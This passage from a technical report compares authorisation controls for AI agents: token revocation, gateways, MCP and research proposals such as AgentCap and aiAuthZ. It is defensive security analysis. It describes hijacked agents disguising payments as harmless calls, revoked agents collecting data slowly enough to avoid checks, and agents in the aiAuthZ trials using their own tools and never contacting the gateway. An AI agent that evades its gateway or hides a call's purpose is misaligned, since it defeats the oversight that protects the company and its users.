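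Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports a related objection from Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity-software company Gluu. He argues that checking only at a gateway means trusting all the traffic behind it, and that every service needs its own policy engine. Gluu has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but an internal signed token does make such checks easier because each service can verify the limits it receives.

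In the other common mixture, the gateway checks inline tokens offline for most calls and introspects them with the issuer only for irreversible actions, such as changing bank details. If the company extended this lookup to payments, and one call in 100 were a payment or a change of bank details, the issuer would receive 50 lookups a second instead of 5,000. In a 10-minute outage, about 30,000 of these calls would have to wait, but agents could keep reading until their tokens expired.

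The gateway has to use the tool and its arguments to decide which calls need the lookup, because a hijacked agent could describe a payment as something harmless. Judging each call's risk separately also misses harm that builds up over many calls. A revoked agent that reads invoices one at a time for 15 minutes never triggers a lookup, but it may collect as much data as a small export contains.

### FirecREST

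FirecREST is a web interface that lets programs run jobs and move files on supercomputers. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed it, mainly for scientists and their workflow software. Palme, Dorsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *FirecREST v2* why the new version checks JWTs offline. They analysed the old version's network traffic and found that frequent token introspection added significantly to response times.

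They use very short-lived tokens to limit the usual drawbacks of offline checks, but don't say how long the tokens last, so readers can't work out the revocation latency.

It is also impossible to tell how much time the offline check saved. Fetching 100 small files took 129.6 seconds with the old version, 19.5 with the new one, and 1.5 once the new version also reused its connections to the supercomputer. The first improvement, nearly sevenfold, combines the offline check with a different kind of web server and fewer health checks on other systems. The further 13-fold improvement came from reusing connections, which has nothing to do with tokens.

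FirecREST can read permissions from a token that lists the supercomputers a user may access, which needs no lookup, or it can ask OpenFGA, a separate permission service, at call time. Palme and colleagues present OpenFGA as the option for detailed rules and for lists too long for a token. With OpenFGA, the same request involves an offline identity check and a live permission check. They report no test of what happens when OpenFGA is down.

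FirecREST downloads the identity providers' public keys when it starts, so an operator would need to make sure it also fetches new ones while running.

### Kubernetes and AWS

Kubernetes runs software across groups of machines called clusters. Each program can have a service account, with a signed JWT as its token. Another service can check that token by sending it to the cluster's central server through the TokenReview interface, or by verifying the signature offline with the cluster's public keys.

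The two checks can give different results for a token tied to one running copy of a program. If an administrator deletes that copy, TokenReview rejects the token, but an offline check accepts it until it expires, typically within about an hour. The Kubernetes project therefore recommends TokenReview. However, the offline check keeps working when the central server is down, so Kubernetes leaves the choice to each service that receives a token, much as Rivest wanted for certificates.

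AWS gives software temporary credentials for a role, which is a set of permissions. Whoever requests the credentials can narrow them with a session policy, either by including the policy's text or by giving the identifier of a stored policy. The credentials then allow only what both the role and the session policy permit. For example, an invoice agent's session could be limited to reading one folder, even if the role can read every folder.

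AWS evaluates permissions at every request, so credentials issued with the policy text included don't work offline as a Biscuit does. An administrator can therefore end a session early by changing the role to deny credentials issued before a given time. The session policy narrows the role's permissions for one session, and the administrator can reduce the role's permissions at any time. These changes take time to spread through AWS. A company that passes a stored policy's identifier should test whether editing that policy affects open sessions before relying on it to do so.

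*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) uses inline session policies to restrict a change to one resource. The shortest session it could request from AWS was 900 seconds. At 5 calls a second, a thief who stole such a credential could make up to 4,500 calls before it expired if nobody changed the role, three times as many as with the company's 5-minute token.

### The Model Context Protocol

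The authorisation specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on OAuth. An MCP server, which offers tools to agents, must check that a token was issued for it. This stops a malicious server from reusing an agent's token elsewhere. The specification doesn't require one token format, so a server can check a signed token offline or introspect an opaque one. Two compliant servers may therefore stop a revoked agent at very different times.

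It also covers less than an invoice agent needs. According to *AgentCap*, the revision of 25 November 2025 has no standard rules for the purpose of each call, the origin of its arguments, the steps that must come before it or the permissions that an agent must not hold together. A payment tool could comply fully and still need its own rules to enforce the $500 limit.

### Three proposals for agents

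AgentCap, the Sovereign Execution Broker and aiAuthZ all move the authorisation decision out of the agent, but they differ in what the agent presents and what the gateway looks up. All three are research proposals with working prototypes, and their tests provide little evidence about long-term use.

Each AgentCap token covers one tool. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The gateway checks for revocation and the remaining budget at each call.

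The signed format helps little in an outage. With a budget of one, the agent needs a new token for every payment, so if the policy engine is down it stops at its next payment, as it would with uncached introspection. Tokens already issued would also be unusable if the gateway lost its revocation and budget records. The paper tests neither failure and gives no revocation delay in seconds. The median time to verify a token was 79.9 microseconds, and a chain of three delegations took 151.4 microseconds. These times exclude network delay.

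AgentCap is also designed to revoke access sooner. Each agent has a trust score, which falls when the gateway refuses a call or the surrounding software marks a result as abnormal. With the default settings, an agent loses permission to write after two such events and all permissions after three. This would stop an agent that keeps trying forbidden payments, but not one that makes harmful payments within its limits, unless the surrounding software marks them as abnormal.

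The Sovereign Execution Broker makes changes to cloud systems on agents' behalf, so the agents hold no credentials for making them. An agent presents a signed certificate for one exact change. The broker checks, among other things, that the certificate is current and unused and that the system hasn't changed too much since approval. It then obtains a short-lived credential and makes the change.

To check for revocation, the broker compares a number in the certificate with a central counter. It fetches the counter every 5 seconds and refuses all changes if its copy is older than that and it can't get a new one. In tests, revocation took 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most, about what a 5-second interval should produce. At 5 calls a second, 26 calls could get through during the longest delay. In a simulated loss of connection, the broker refused all 1,000 test requests made after its copy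 of the counter had expired. He and Yu didn't measure how much legitimate work a real outage would stop.

Raising the counter invalidates every certificate issued earlier, so a manager who wanted to stop agent 0417 would also block the pending changes of the other 999 agents until each got a new certificate.

The 5-second copy also saves little time. Fetching the counter took a median of 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.03 for reading the stored copy. The broker adds about 137 milliseconds to a change on AWS, mostly to inspect the system and obtain the credential, so a fresh lookup would make the broker less than 2% slower. Response time is a weak reason to cache the status for rare, irreversible actions. The broker wouldn't suit the invoice fleet's ordinary calls, since AWS began refusing its requests for credentials at about 240 a second.

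Some figures in He and Yu's paper may be unreliable. Its text gives 105.2 milliseconds for obtaining an AWS credential, but its measurements list 46.7 milliseconds. The paper also reports using Kubernetes tokens that last 60 seconds, although Kubernetes normally rejects requests for tokens that last less than 10 minutes.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the policy on a gateway, a separate machine that the agent has no credentials to access. The user signs each message, and every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway then applies the rules for that user's role, along with limits on arguments and call rates. An administrator can change a rule without replacing any tokens, because the rules are on the gateway.

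Tying authorisation to a recent message suits an agent that is chatting with a person better than one that works for days, because each verified message authorises calls for only a limited time. An unattended invoice agent would need another system to keep signing messages for it, and whoever controlled that system could keep the agent running.

Kodathala reports that the gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds, and compares this with a median of 53 milliseconds for another system that consults a cloud registry. The comparison is misleading because the lower figure covers only the gateway's decision, while the higher one includes a remote lookup. An agent on another machine would have to wait for the network in both cases.

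aiAuthZ has no outage test either, and its behaviour would depend on the installation. In trials with two agent programs that still had their own file, shell and web tools, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. Such an agent could carry on during an outage with no checks at all. If the passwords and keys for outside services exist only on the gateway, as Kodathala recommends, the agent loses access to those services when the gateway fails.

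| | AgentCap | Sovereign Execution Broker | aiAuthZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent presents | A signed token for one tool | A signed certificate for one change | The identifier of a signed user message |
| What the gateway checks against current records | Revocation and remaining budget | Revocation, policy version and the state of the system | The user's role, rules for arguments and call rates |
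| Measured revocation delay | None | 2.6 seconds on average, 5.2 at most | None |
| Test with the policy service unreachable | None | Simulated; refuses after 5 seconds | None |
| Measured time per call | 0.08 ms to verify a token | 28 ms on Kubernetes, 137 ms on AWS | Up to 0.03 ms to decide |

The security tests show that checks outside the model can stop forbidden calls, but they didn't measure how quickly AgentCap or aiAuthZ would stop an agent after someone withdrew its permission. With GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, AgentCap reduced successful attacks from 33% to zero, and aiAuthZ blocked all seven attacker-directed calls in its banking trial, along with one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

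### Official guidance

Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) set a baseline token lifetime in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a December 2025 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for federal agencies and their cloud providers. They allow the lifetime to vary with other protections, such as revocation and detection of stolen tokens. This fits the first table, in which a feed makes longer-lived tokens acceptable. They also recommend that each token name the service it is for and the permissions it grants.

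Reviewers of the draft were asked whether its recommended lifetimes were right, so a company should take any specific figures from the released report, which NIST's *News & Updates* dates to 15 September 2026. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or another policy requires it. The guidance mostly covers systems that rely on signed tokens, so it doesn't establish whether inline or reference tokens are better.

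NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that he expects tokens to adapt to agents instead of disappearing, and that NIST wanted to start a project on how agents act on people's behalf. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists agent identity with narrowly scoped credentials among the most frequent requests in filings to NIST, along with an enforcement layer that follows fixed rules.

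Galluzzo's main advice to companies is to protect their signing keys, which matters most for inline tokens. Anyone who steals the issuer's key can create tokens that pass every offline check. A revocation feed won't help at first, because the issuer never created those tokens and can't list their serial numbers. The company has to make every gateway stop trusting the key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it. A forged reference token fails at the first lookup, because the issuer has no record of it.
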